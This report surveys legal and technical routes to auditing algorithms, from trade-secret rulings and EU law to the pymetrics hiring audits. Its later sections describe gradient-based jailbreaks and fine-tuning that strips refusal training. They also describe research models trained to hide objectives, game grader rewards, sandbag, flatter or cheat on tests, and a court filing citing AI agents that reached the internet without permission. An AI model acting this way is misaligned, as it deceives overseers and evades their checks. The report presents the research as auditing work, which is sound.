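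The justices also knew little about the tool. Northpointe asked to file a brief, and the court refused. In a concurring opinion in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, one justice objected to that refusal, saying that most judges are generalists who need help with such research. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts.

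Disputes over the privilege itself have mostly concerned forensic software, such as programs that estimate how likely it is that a suspect's DNA is in a mixed sample. Courts in New York, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Washington all refused to let defendants see such code, according to the ABA Journal's *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice*. The law professor Rebecca Wexler, whose work the journal draws on, argues that criminal courts should not recognise the privilege at all, mainly because it is unnecessary. A judge can already order the defence to keep the code confidential, as judges routinely do when companies sue each other, and there is little reason to think that a defendant's expert is more likely to leak it than a business rival's. The privilege also gives owners more protection than ordinary trade-secret law, which punishes misuse of a secret but does not guarantee that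 no outsider will ever see it.

Wexler also disputes the privilege's supposedly long history. In *Questioning Trade Secret Privileges in Criminal Cases*, a review of Wexler's work, Samuelson (2017) points out that in most states the privilege comes from judges' past decisions, so judges could correct it without new legislation. The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act of 2021, which Wexler (2025) lists among the bills that took up the proposal, would have abolished the privilege for forensic software in federal criminal cases, but Congress did not pass it.

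Some defendants have obtained source code through the courts. In 2016 a federal judge in New York ordered the city's medical examiner to give a defendant's experts the code of its own DNA program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, and later allowed the code to be made public. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered access to TrueAllele, a commercial DNA program, under a protective order. The court reasoned that the defence could not properly challenge the program's reliability unless independent experts had examined the code. A judge can also review a decision that relies on a secret program without ordering the program's disclosure. Houston teachers sued their school district for deciding whom to dismiss using performance scores that a private company calculated by a secret method. In 2017 a federal judge let their due process claim go to trial because they had no way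 to check the scores, and the district settled.

### Terms of service and computer-misuse law

Trade-secret law permits testing, but other rules can make it risky. Many large websites' terms of service forbid fake accounts and automated scraping, two of the main methods of input-output auditing. Someone who breaks the terms may face a ban or a lawsuit. For years, American researchers also feared prison. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access, and prosecutors had argued that this could include violating a site's terms.

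Sandvig and Karahalios, who co-wrote the 2014 proposal for algorithm audits, joined other researchers in challenging the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in court. Two of their fellow plaintiffs planned to create fictitious jobseekers and vacancies on employment websites to test whether the sites discriminated. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington held that breaking a public website's terms is not in itself a crime under the Act. The judge then dismissed the case as moot because the planned research would not violate the Act.

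The US Supreme Court narrowed the Act nationwide a year later, in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The court ruled 6–3 that he had not exceeded authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database and his purpose did not matter. Under the ruling, people exceed their access when they enter files or folders that are off limits to them. The court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but did not decide whether written terms can close it or only technical barriers such as passwords.

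In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges merely because someone had broken a website's terms, for example by creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental sites. The department can withdraw that policy, and companies can still sue for breach of contract or close accounts. In 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of researchers at New York University whose volunteers used a browser plug-in to record the political advertisements they saw.

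### Technical locks

Sometimes the auditor already has a copy of the program, in a car, a voting machine or a phone app, but the manufacturer has encrypted it. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998) forbids circumventing a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, including software. The ban can apply even to someone who owns the device and does not intend to copy anything.

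Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on bypassing software locks. One exemption, first granted in 2015 and renewed since, covers good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices. It may not protect someone looking for racial bias in a program, because bias is not usually a flaw that a hacker could exploit.

In 2024 researchers asked for a new exemption from section 1201 to study bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Copyright Office recommended that the Librarian reject the request, and the Librarian agreed. Without dismissing the research, the office found that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their online services through account bans and terms of use, which an exemption would not change. The current exemptions run until October 2027.

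### Trade agreements

Governments can agree by treaty not to demand source code. Article 19.16 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since 2020, bars each country from requiring access to the source code of software owned by a company from another member country, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of its sale or use. The clause grew out of American companies' complaints that foreign governments, especially China's, were making them hand over technology in exchange for market access.

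The clause does not restrict private auditors, and the United States remains free to demand code from American companies. An exception also lets a regulator or court obtain the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, as long as there are safeguards against leaks. If Mexico's authorities suspected an American lender of discriminating, they could therefore ask for its code. A law requiring every hiring program to undergo an independent code review before going on sale is a harder case, because the review would be a condition of sale and a private auditing firm is not obviously a "regulatory body". The clause may therefore discourage routine checks more than investigations of suspected wrongdoing.

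American support for such clauses has weakened. In October 2023 the US government stopped backing a similar rule in negotiations at the World Trade Organization, saying it wanted room to regulate technology companies at home.

### Do the commercial reasons justify refusing a confidential review?

A provider may have good reasons not to publish its code, but fewer of those reasons justify withholding it from a reviewer who has promised to keep it confidential.

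Developers usually withhold source code because they fear that competitors will copy it. Developers of forensic software argue that disclosure can cost them revenue, and a competitor who got the code could skip years of work. But a provider can reject reviewers who work for competitors, bar reviewers from joining a competitor for a time afterwards, and sue those who reveal what they saw. Pymetrics, which makes hiring tests, let researchers examine its code and stayed in business. According to the patent law blog Written Description (2017), the legal scholar Natalie Ram goes further, arguing that criminal justice tools don't need trade secrecy for efficient levels of innovation.

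Security is a more serious concern, since an attacker who has the code can search it for flaws. This is a strong reason to limit the number of copies and to review the code on a computer that is not connected to the internet, but a weak reason to refuse all access when the provider's own engineers, and often outside contractors, already work with the code every day. Providers also worry that people will game a system once they know its rules. A bank, for example, has good reason to keep fraudsters from learning what triggers its fraud alerts, but it could still show the rules to a reviewer who keeps them confidential.

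Source code rarely contains personal details, so showing it to outsiders poses little risk to customers' privacy. The risk is much greater with training data, and to some extent with weights, because large models can memorise passages of the text they learned from. A provider can reasonably insist that reviewers use records stripped of names, or work only on its premises.

Companies also withhold source code because a review could expose them to liability, and confidentiality does less to address this concern than the others. If a reviewer finds that the system breaks the law and the company keeps using it, a later court may treat the violation as knowing. Plaintiffs may also be able to demand the review's findings. A company has good reason to avoid creating such evidence, but a court or regulator investigating whether it broke the law has no reason to accept this as an excuse. Some companies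 commission audits through their lawyers, hoping that legal privilege will keep the results private, and the public then learns nothing from them.

### Protective orders

Confidential code review is already common in lawsuits between companies. A judge issues a protective order, which typically lets named lawyers and experts read the code on an offline computer, print a limited number of pages and use what they learn only in that case. Audits outside court can use other secure arrangements.

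A recent patent case tested whether experts may use AI tools to review source code. Sectra, a Swedish company that sells secure communications, is suing Cisco and Fortinet in Texas over a patent on switching mobile devices between Wi-Fi and cellular connections. It wanted to analyse the defendants' source code with AI tools, and argued that the protective order allowed them as "licensed software". Judge Robert Schroeder refused on December 4, 2026, Law360 (2026) reported. The order let the owner of the code approve any software used in the review, and the judge found the defendants' fear that an AI tool might "break out of the sandbox" and leak the code reasonable. Cisco and Fortinet had pointed to recent incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got onto the internet without permission. Sectra replied that this was impossible on computers with no connection.

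The judge saw Sectra's request as largely a matter of convenience and cost. Sectra's experts can still read the code themselves, but a newsroom or a defendant with a public defender may not be able to afford to have a large program read by hand. The ruling is a brief order by one trial judge, based on the wording of one protective order, and lawyers can negotiate for permission to use AI tools when they draft the next one. Even without those tools, Sectra has far more access to the code of two companies it is suing than Loomis had to the tool that helped send him to prison.

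### Spain's BOSCO ruling

People have a stronger claim to code when a government owns it. In Spain, poorer households can get a discount on their electricity bills, and government software called BOSCO checks whether each applicant qualifies. The electricity company enters the applicant's details, and BOSCO returns a yes or a no. It normally gives no reason for a refusal.

The Digital Freedom Fund's *Fighting for Algorithmic Transparency in Spain* reports that Civio, a non-profit newsroom, looked into BOSCO after dozens of calls from people who had been wrongly turned down. In 2018 Civio asked for the program's documentation and source code. According to FSFE (2026), a free-software group, Spain's transparency council granted it the technical specification and test results but refused the code, citing intellectual property and personal data. Civio discovered from the documents alone that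 BOSCO was rejecting people who were entitled to the discount. It went to court for the code to look for further errors.

Two lower courts sided with the government. They relied on an official's report that an attacker with the code could find an unknown flaw and use it to read applicants' records, reach tax and social security data, or mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers. In September 2025 the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025) overturned those decisions and ordered the government to hand over the code.

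Spain's Supreme Court considered each objection separately. It accepted that the state held the copyright, but noted that copyright exists mainly to reward investment in a market, whereas the government had written BOSCO to carry out a public duty. In the court's view, a ban on sharing the code, a promise of limited use or a duty of confidentiality could easily reduce the risk of misuse. The code contained no applicants' personal data. The judges observed that disclosure makes any program's security weaknesses more serious, but reasoned that if this were enough to refuse, nobody could ever obtain public code. They added that outside scrutiny can also help to find and fix flaws, and that Spain had published the code of its own Covid-tracing app.

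The court also held that the government's account of how BOSCO worked was not enough, because Civio needed the code to check in detail whether the program followed the law. This reasoning suits BOSCO particularly well, because programmers translated its rules by hand from legislation. For a learned model like the lender's, the same order would not cover the weights, which contain most of the rule.

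The ruling does not extend to private companies' software, and the court's reasoning on copyright depended on the state's ownership of the code. Even in this case, Civio was still waiting for the code at the end of 2025, and it made enforcing the judgment one of its goals for 2026. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) reported in August that Civio was preparing to use the judgment to request other public algorithms, including ones in social security and employment services.

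### European regulators and researchers

The EU's AI Act gives regulators access, but not the public. Under Article 74, national authorities that supervise high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring and hiring tools, can see a provider's documentation and its training and test data. They can obtain the source code, which they must keep confidential, only if they need it to assess the system's compliance and only after tests and documents have failed to settle the question. In effect, they must try an input-output audit first. These powers will matter little for some time, because EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone the main duties for such systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

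Article 92 covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model if the provider's information is insufficient or the Office suspects a serious risk at EU level, and it can appoint independent experts to help. It can ask for access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's power to enforce these rules began on August 2, 2026.

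Researchers have a separate right to data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must let qualifying researchers collect publicly accessible data, such as public posts and view counts. Since October 2025, vetted researchers have also been able to request internal data to study serious risks to society. They apply to a national regulator and must show that they are independent of commercial interests and can protect the data. A platform can ask the regulator to change the request if it would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but the platform must propose another way to provide what the researchers need. Researchers mostly receive data about what a platform did, while regulators can also order the platform to explain how its algorithms work.

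The Commission has been slow to enforce the Act, but it has started to. In October 2025 it reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. In December it issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, partly for obstructing researchers' access. X challenged the decision in court. None of this would help the refused loan applicant, because her lender is not a large platform. She could ask for an explanation under data protection law, but the lender may invoke trade secrets there too. The EU's highest court addressed that conflict in its 2025 *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment.

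### A replica of Thalamus Cortex

People who cannot get access to a system sometimes build their own version of it. Chad Markey, a medical student in the United States, applied to 82 hospital training programs for 2026 and was surprised by how many rejected him. He had good grades and at least ten published papers, but he had also taken three leaves of absence for a severe autoimmune disease, and his record described those leaves as voluntary. *WIRED* investigated his story, and Futurism summarised its report. Markey suspected Cortex, a tool from the company Thalamus that about 1,500 programs use to review applications.

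*The Algorithm Ate My Residency (And Other Stories for Employers)*, an article by the law firm Kelley Drye that Mondaq republished, reports that he requested his data under New Hampshire's privacy law, studied the company's patents and, with the help of AI coding tools, built a program based on them. He then ran 6,000 invented applicants through it. His program strongly favoured applications that described a leave in accurate medical terms over those that gave "personal reasons".

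Thalamus denied that it had scored or ranked applicants in that cycle. The AAMC, the association of American medical schools, likewise says that Cortex does not score, sort or reject anyone. It says Cortex extracts grades from transcripts, compares them within and across schools, and uses AI to read personal statements for certain characteristics, starting with interest in an academic career.

The replica does not prove how Cortex works, although Kelley Drye's article treats it as proof. A patent describes something a company might build, and the product may omit or change parts of it. Markey also had to fill gaps in the patents with his own choices or the output of his coding tools. Tan and colleagues imitated secret scoring systems by training models on the real systems' scores. Markey had no such scores, so he could not match his replica's behaviour to that of Cortex.

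Futurism also cites as evidence the ten offers Markey got after writing directly to hospitals. But a personal email draws attention to an application whether or not software had buried it, and the leaves of absence may have put off human reviewers without any software being involved. Only five of the 82 programs told *WIRED* they did not use Cortex, which doesn't establish that the other 77 did.

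The company's denial does not settle the matter either, because Thalamus has acknowledged that Cortex had trouble reading some transcripts, and a program director who sees a wrong grade may turn an applicant down even if the software ranks nobody. An auditor would have to run paired tests on Cortex itself to find out whether the wording of a leave of absence affects what it shows. The auditor would also need the hospitals' records of what their reviewers saw and whom they invited to interview to find out whether the wording affected Markey's chances.

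## What does access to code or model internals add?

Three teams have checked whether pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants, treated racial groups fairly, each with different evidence. Pymetrics built a separate model for each job. Applicants played short online games adapted from psychology experiments, and the model scored how closely their play resembled that of the employer's successful staff. The company recommended those who scored above a threshold, and employers typically rejected the rest. Pymetrics promised never to release a model that broke the four-fifths rule.

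The company's own researchers compared selection rates across all applications and found no gap that would prompt scrutiny under US employment law. Academics at Northeastern University then read the code and agreed that it did what the company promised. Later, a Stanford-led team obtained four years of the company's recommendations and found that one in ten positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants.

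### What the code showed

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the pymetrics code audit. In summer 2020, pymetrics gave the auditors internal manuals and eight of the notebooks in which its data scientists build models. One notebook was blank, and the other seven came from finished jobs. The auditors also got the data for one of those jobs. They worked on a virtual machine that pymetrics had set up to keep the code from leaking.

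To build a model, a data scientist compared the gameplay of 50 to 100 successful employees with that of a sample of other players. The code then tested the model on a separate set of past players, usually more than 10,000, who had reported their race and sex. If the model broke the four-fifths rule, the data scientist had to look for another.

The auditors confirmed that the code calculated the impact ratio correctly and that the models did not use race, sex or an obvious proxy such as a zip code. They then acted as a dishonest employer and supplied staff data designed to produce a biased model. Every route through the code still ended at the fairness test, but nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from ignoring a failed test and uploading the model. To prevent this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer, which the auditors considered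 reasonable protection.

The auditors also looked at how the code handled missing data. When a player skipped part of a game, the code filled the gap with the median for all players, although some groups skipped more than others and groups often played differently. They tried other ways of filling the gaps, and the fairness results barely changed.

An outsider with only a list of decisions could have learned almost none of this. The list would not show whether race was an input or whether an employee could skip the test.

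The auditors took several steps to protect their independence. Pymetrics paid the university, not the individual auditors, before seeing the findings. The project's web page, *Algorithm Audits*, includes the contract, the budget and an agreement in which the lead auditor promised not to work for a competitor. Pymetrics had 30 days to fix any problem before the auditors could discuss it publicly. Four pymetrics employees co-authored the paper, which states that they did not write or alter the methods or results. In the auditors' own report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the section on model training is blank because pymetrics asked the auditors to remove its contents.

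Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed, with qualifications. They had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule and not to test combinations of race and gender, such as Black women. They did not examine whether the games predict who will do a job well, or check the yearly tests that pymetrics said it ran on models already in use. They also warned that the past players in the test set might not resemble the applicants for a particular job.

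### What the decisions showed

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications that pymetrics scored between December 2018 and December 2022. They came from 3,372,132 people applying for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Overall, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule and agrees with the company's own analysis.

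Following US guidelines, the team then calculated the ratio for each position and found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.62% of positions. A combined figure can hide this, as in the hypothetical case of a vendor with two jobs.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 120 of 200 (60%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 1.17 |
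| Finance job | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Both together | 240 of 400 (60%) | 220 of 400 (55%) | 0.92 |

The finance job fails the rule by a wide margin, and the gap is far too large to be due to chance (z = −4). The warehouse job passes because white applicants succeed at 86% of the rate for Black applicants. The combined results look fine, but Black applicants for the finance job are still at a disadvantage.

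Pooling results across jobs can hide bias even if the vendor favours white applicants for both jobs. Suppose the warehouse model recommends 80% of white and 72% of Black applicants, and the finance model recommends 40% and 28%. If 300 of 400 Black applicants choose the warehouse and 300 of 400 white applicants choose finance, the combined rates are 61% for Black applicants and 50% for white ones. The vendor appears to favour Black applicants because more of them applied for the job that was easier to get.

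For the real data, Bommasani and colleagues flagged a position only if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions with enough Black applicants to test, 136 met both conditions. A standard correction for multiple tests, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%, left 82. These positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants for these jobs at the same rate as the most successful group, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward.

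The figures lack race data for 59.83% of applicants. The team did not guess the missing answers, and it left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had given their race. It expects the true amount of adverse impact to be higher than reported because many positions went untested. That is plausible for the total number of people affected, but the rates could be too high or too low if applicants who gave their race differed from those who didn't. The team also compared each group with whichever group did best for that position, which tends to exaggerate gaps when groups are small.

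The code audit and the later study can both be right. Wilson's team confirmed that pymetrics tested its standard models on past players before releasing them, while Bommasani's team measured outcomes for real applicants. A model might have a ratio of 0.85 among past players from many countries and industries, and 0.75 among applicants to one bank. Some clients also had customised versions, which the code audit did not cover. Pymetrics said it replaced deployed models that failed later tests, but neither team checked how often it did so. The code audit therefore supports a conclusion about the company's procedure in 2020, but does not show that applicants for every job got fair results.

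Studying decisions also has limits. A legal challenge to adverse impact may depend on whether the employer had a less discriminatory alternative. Bommasani's team could not say whether one existed because it had not seen how pymetrics developed and chose its models. Someone with the training data and code could have built alternatives and compared them.

The team did get some help of this kind when it asked pymetrics to score 1,000 randomly chosen applicants with 495 of its models. This was possible because a model always gives the same gameplay the same score. Of the 939 people who were successfully scored, each was recommended by at least 52 models. Yet in the real data, 4% of people who applied for ten positions got no recommendations, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Fake résumés sent from outside would probably not have revealed this pattern, because detecting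 it requires following the same real people from one employer to the next.

Pymetrics provided the data voluntarily, under a contract that ran until the end of 2025. The company had 30 days to review the paper and could demand the removal of confidential information, but it could not block the findings. The researchers could not share the data and had to delete it within 24 hours of the contract's end, so other academics can't easily check the results. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and suggest that legislators consider requiring such access.

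### Is an audit supposed to find the cause?

Casper and colleagues, who defined the levels of access that auditors now commonly distinguish, give five reasons for their view that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who runs an auditing company, replied in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on the blog mathbabe. She says all five reasons are wrong, though she accepts several as true and denies that they matter.

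The clearest factual dispute is over how much an audit of inputs and outputs can cover. Casper and colleagues argue that a system has too many possible inputs to test, so auditors must guess which ones matter and will miss unusual failures. O'Neil answers that her audits don't involve guessing, because she uses all the historical data she can get and looks at how the system treated actual people.

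This is a good answer for a lender or a hiring company with years of records, and the pymetrics study shows how much such records can reveal. It is a weaker answer for a new chatbot, which has no history, or for a failure that nobody has triggered yet. O'Neil's method also requires more access than the name "black box" suggests, because she gets her data from companies that cooperate or from regulators that can demand it. A journalist who can only send queries to a system could not do the same audit.

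Casper and colleagues also point out that black-box access prevents auditors from studying a system's parts separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, for example, auditors cannot tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked its answer. O'Neil agrees, but thinks an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, and whoever fixes the problem should find out where it is. She gives the same reply to the complaint that black-box tests offer little help with repairs. An auditor who also sells repairs would have a reason to find problems, or to find only the ones that are easy to fix.

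On this point they disagree about what an audit is for, and no experiment could settle that. But O'Neil's own example shows why a client might want to know the cause. She mentions Black patients and Optum, whose software helped hospitals choose patients for extra care. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. They could also explain why, because they knew that the software predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and hospitals spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. The scores and health records were enough to establish the harm, but knowing what the model predicted also showed how to reduce it, by training the model to predict health instead of cost.

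The dispute over misleading results is partly about facts and partly about what an audit is for. Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple tests for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the system to pass them. O'Neil replies that an auditor does not need to care about the reasoning if the system consistently passes a good set of tests. Whether it will keep passing them when the applicants change is a factual question that the test results may not be enough to answer. Pymetrics consistently passed one test but failed another that used the same decisions.

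Casper and colleagues come closest to agreeing with O'Neil about explanations. They consider explanations from black-box methods unreliable, but hope that access to a model's internals will produce better ones. O'Neil thinks explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense and would rather test for harm.

The choice between these positions should depend on how the result will be used. A newspaper asking whether a lender refuses more people from one district needs the lender's decisions. A regulator that has to order a specific change, or a plaintiff looking for a less discriminatory alternative, has much more use for the code, the training data and the model.

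### What auditors can do with the internals

White-box access lets an auditor search for failures faster. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether any text will make a chatbot give instructions it normally refuses to give. With black-box access, the auditor writes prompts, reads the replies and tries again. With white-box access, the auditor can use the model's gradients to estimate which word changes would most increase the chance of a forbidden reply, make the best one and repeat. This often produces strings of gibberish that no human tester would think of.

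Outsiders can sometimes get around a lack of access by developing such an attack on a model whose weights are public and trying it on a closed one. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began this way. If an attack fails to transfer, though, that is only weak evidence that a search run directly on the closed model would also have failed.

Auditors who can fine-tune a model can also check whether its training removed an ability or only suppressed it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning on a small number of new examples can undo much of that training. If the model then explains how to make a weapon, the knowledge was probably there before the fine-tuning, and anyone who steals or downloads the weights could get to it the same way.

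The internals can also show what information a model has. In an example from Casper and colleagues, an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics could train a simple program to guess from the chatbot's activations whether a user is liberal or conservative. If no such program did better than chance, the chatbot would have little basis for treating the two groups differently. If one did, that would not show that the chatbot panders, since a model can encode information without using it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a model trained to keep a secret told a user that it had no information about the user's gender, while its activations carried a strong signal for "female". The activations contradicted the model's answer, but they did not show that gender affected any other answer.

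To find out whether a model uses such information, an auditor can change it inside the model. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) developed a bias audit of this kind in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*. They begin with texts that a model associates to different degrees with women or men, and work out which direction in its activations corresponds to gender. They then give the model an application with no explicit mention of gender and alter its activations:

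h′ = h₀ + λv

Here h₀ is the model's internal representation of the application with the gender component removed, v is the gender direction, and λ is a number the auditor varies from −1 for one gender to 1 for the other. If the model does not use gender, its decision should stay the same as λ changes.

The team tried this on four simulated tasks, including credit scoring and college admissions. It consistently found that the models depended on protected attributes such as gender, even where a standard test that changed the words in the application showed little or no bias. Casper and colleagues would predict this result, but it does not refute O'Neil, because the team confirmed the risk with a different black-box test. A better choice of inputs could therefore have revealed the risk without access to the internals. Altering activations can also put a model in a state that no real application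 would produce, just as a poorly designed paired test can describe an applicant who could not exist. The method provides good evidence that a model can use gender in a decision, but an auditor would still need realistic applications to estimate how many people this affects.

### Experiments with planted behaviours

Researchers can compare levels of access directly by training a model to pursue a hidden objective and seeing which investigators find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit mistakes in the automated graders that developers use to train chatbots. They trained it on invented documents claiming, for example, that the graders gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them, and the model added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. They also trained it not to reveal what it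 was doing. Four teams then had three days to investigate, knowing only that something might be wrong.

Four teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The successful teams' methods included studying the model's activations, provoking it with unusual prompts and searching the training data.

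The result favours deeper access, but it comes from four teams and one model. Every successful team had both the weights and the training data, so it is unclear how much each one helped. The training data contained the invented documents about the graders, so a team could find the secret by searching for the right words. The data behind a real model's bias may contain no such clue. A second contest, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), involved models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities, and black-box access was again not enough to identify them.

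Human teams are expensive, and they cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor in *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours. One behaviour is to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another is a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The models learned these behaviours from either example conversations or invented documents describing them, and then went through one of two kinds of training not to confess. The agent questioned each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the planted behaviour was right.

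With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. One had the agent write the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue. Another had the model write the user's next message. The most successful gave the model plain text to complete, with no chat format.

These techniques did not help when the agent had to write its own prompts, with success rates of about 35%. They worked when a second language model generated many varied prompts, so much of the benefit came from trying a wider range of them.

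The tools that used the models' internals did worse on average, and their performance depended heavily on how the team had trained the models. On the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they made the agent slightly less successful than it was with chat alone. One tool meant to make models more honest cut the overall rate to 22.3%, because models falsely confessed to faults and the agent wasted time investigating them.

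Access to internals helped a great deal in individual cases. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent detected this in one of 16 runs on one such model. With a tool that breaks activations into recognisable topics, it succeeded in eight runs, because the topics included AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted it to ask about them. Two of the best black-box tools led to success in 15 runs. None of the internal tools helped with the models that flattered Anthropic's researchers. When the agent had those models write the user's messages, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent could guess the models' behaviour from that.

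Sheshadri and colleagues also found that an agent could have good evidence and fail to interpret it correctly. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The output of a tool for examining the model's internals pointed clearly to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model now well behind the best, so a stronger agent might make better use of the same evidence.

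AuditBench weakens the claim that access to internals is always better, but it does not show that outsiders have the access they need. Even the best black-box methods require the provider's permission, because ordinary chatbot users cannot write the beginning of a model's reply or remove the chat format. The agent also never saw the training data, which the successful human teams had. And researchers put these behaviours into the models with short, narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than a bias that develops gradually. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which uses similar tests, cautions that a tool's success with planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones.

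### What outsiders learned from X's code

When a company publishes its code, the public can inspect only the parts that the company chooses to release. In March 2023 Twitter, now X, published much of the code that selects posts for users' feeds. It withheld the training data, the model's weights, and code that it said could compromise users' safety or privacy.

Readers of the code quickly found labels showing whether the author of a post was Elon Musk, a Democrat or a Republican. The company said it used the labels only to measure how changes affected different groups, and it removed them. Readers could not tell from the code what employees had done with those measurements.

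The most informative part was a formula. For each post, a neural network predicted the chances that a user would like it, reply to it, report it and so on, and the system combined those predictions. In the version that the company documented in April 2023, the score included

0.5 × P(like) + 1 × P(repost) + 13.5 × P(reply) − 369 × P(report)

where P is the predicted chance of each action. A 1% chance of a reply therefore added 0.135 to the score, more than a 20% chance of a like. These numbers were a choice by the company's staff, and outsiders could now criticise it.

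But outsiders could not calculate any post's score, because the predictions came from the network whose weights the company had withheld. If the network predicted more replies to angry posts, the formula would push those posts up the feed, and the published code would not reveal this. To find out whether this happened, outsiders still had to collect real feeds and compare them with what the same users would have seen in chronological order.

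X published a new version in January 2026. Its developers had replaced nearly all the hand-written rules with a model based on Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, so even more of the system's behaviour now depended on learned weights. The release also left out the numbers that set how much a like, a reply or a report counts, which had been the most useful part of the 2023 code.

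## What do laws give people in place of the code?

Laws on automated decisions usually give people either reasons for an individual decision or figures showing how different groups fared, rather than a right to see the code. EU law relies mainly on reasons. US law requires lenders to give reasons, and New York City requires employers that use hiring software to provide figures.

### The Dun & Bradstreet case

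An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a significant decision about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what that phrase requires.

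Austria's data protection authority had already ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain her score to the customer, whom the court calls CK. The company pleaded trade secrecy, but a federal court ruled against it in 2019. The company had told CK only that its method gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which did not let her understand her score. When she asked Vienna's city council to enforce the ruling, the council decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although the company had told her nothing new.

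CK went back to court, and the judges in Vienna noticed that the information she had received was probably false. It showed her as having very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. A court-appointed expert listed what the company should disclose: her data, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earn the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, which would have let her check the disclosures through a small input-output audit.

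The EU court ruled on February 27, 2025, that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which data the company used, and the company cannot refuse to explain the calculation because it is complex.

Handing over the algorithm does not satisfy this duty. The right exists so that people can contest a decision, and the court held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is concise and intelligible enough for that. A full list of the weights in the invented lender's model would be accurate but meaningless to most applicants. The court suggested that a company could tell people how much a change in their data would have affected the result. For example, the lender might write that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had three more years of credit history. An auditor with black-box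 access could test that claim, but other changes might have had the same effect, and the lender would choose which to mention.

The court also required Dun & Bradstreet to explain why the real assessment differed from the score it had sent to CK. But the court did not adopt the expert's list or hold that people must receive enough information to verify an explanation themselves.

### What happens to a claimed trade secret

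A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court weighs the two sides' interests and decides whether the person may see all, part or none of it, but the person must still learn something. The EU court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, because the authority or court must weigh each case separately.

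The company therefore no longer decides whether its own secrecy claim succeeds. An official who receives the formula could also use it to check the explanation, even if the applicant never sees the formula, but the judgment does not require the official to do so.

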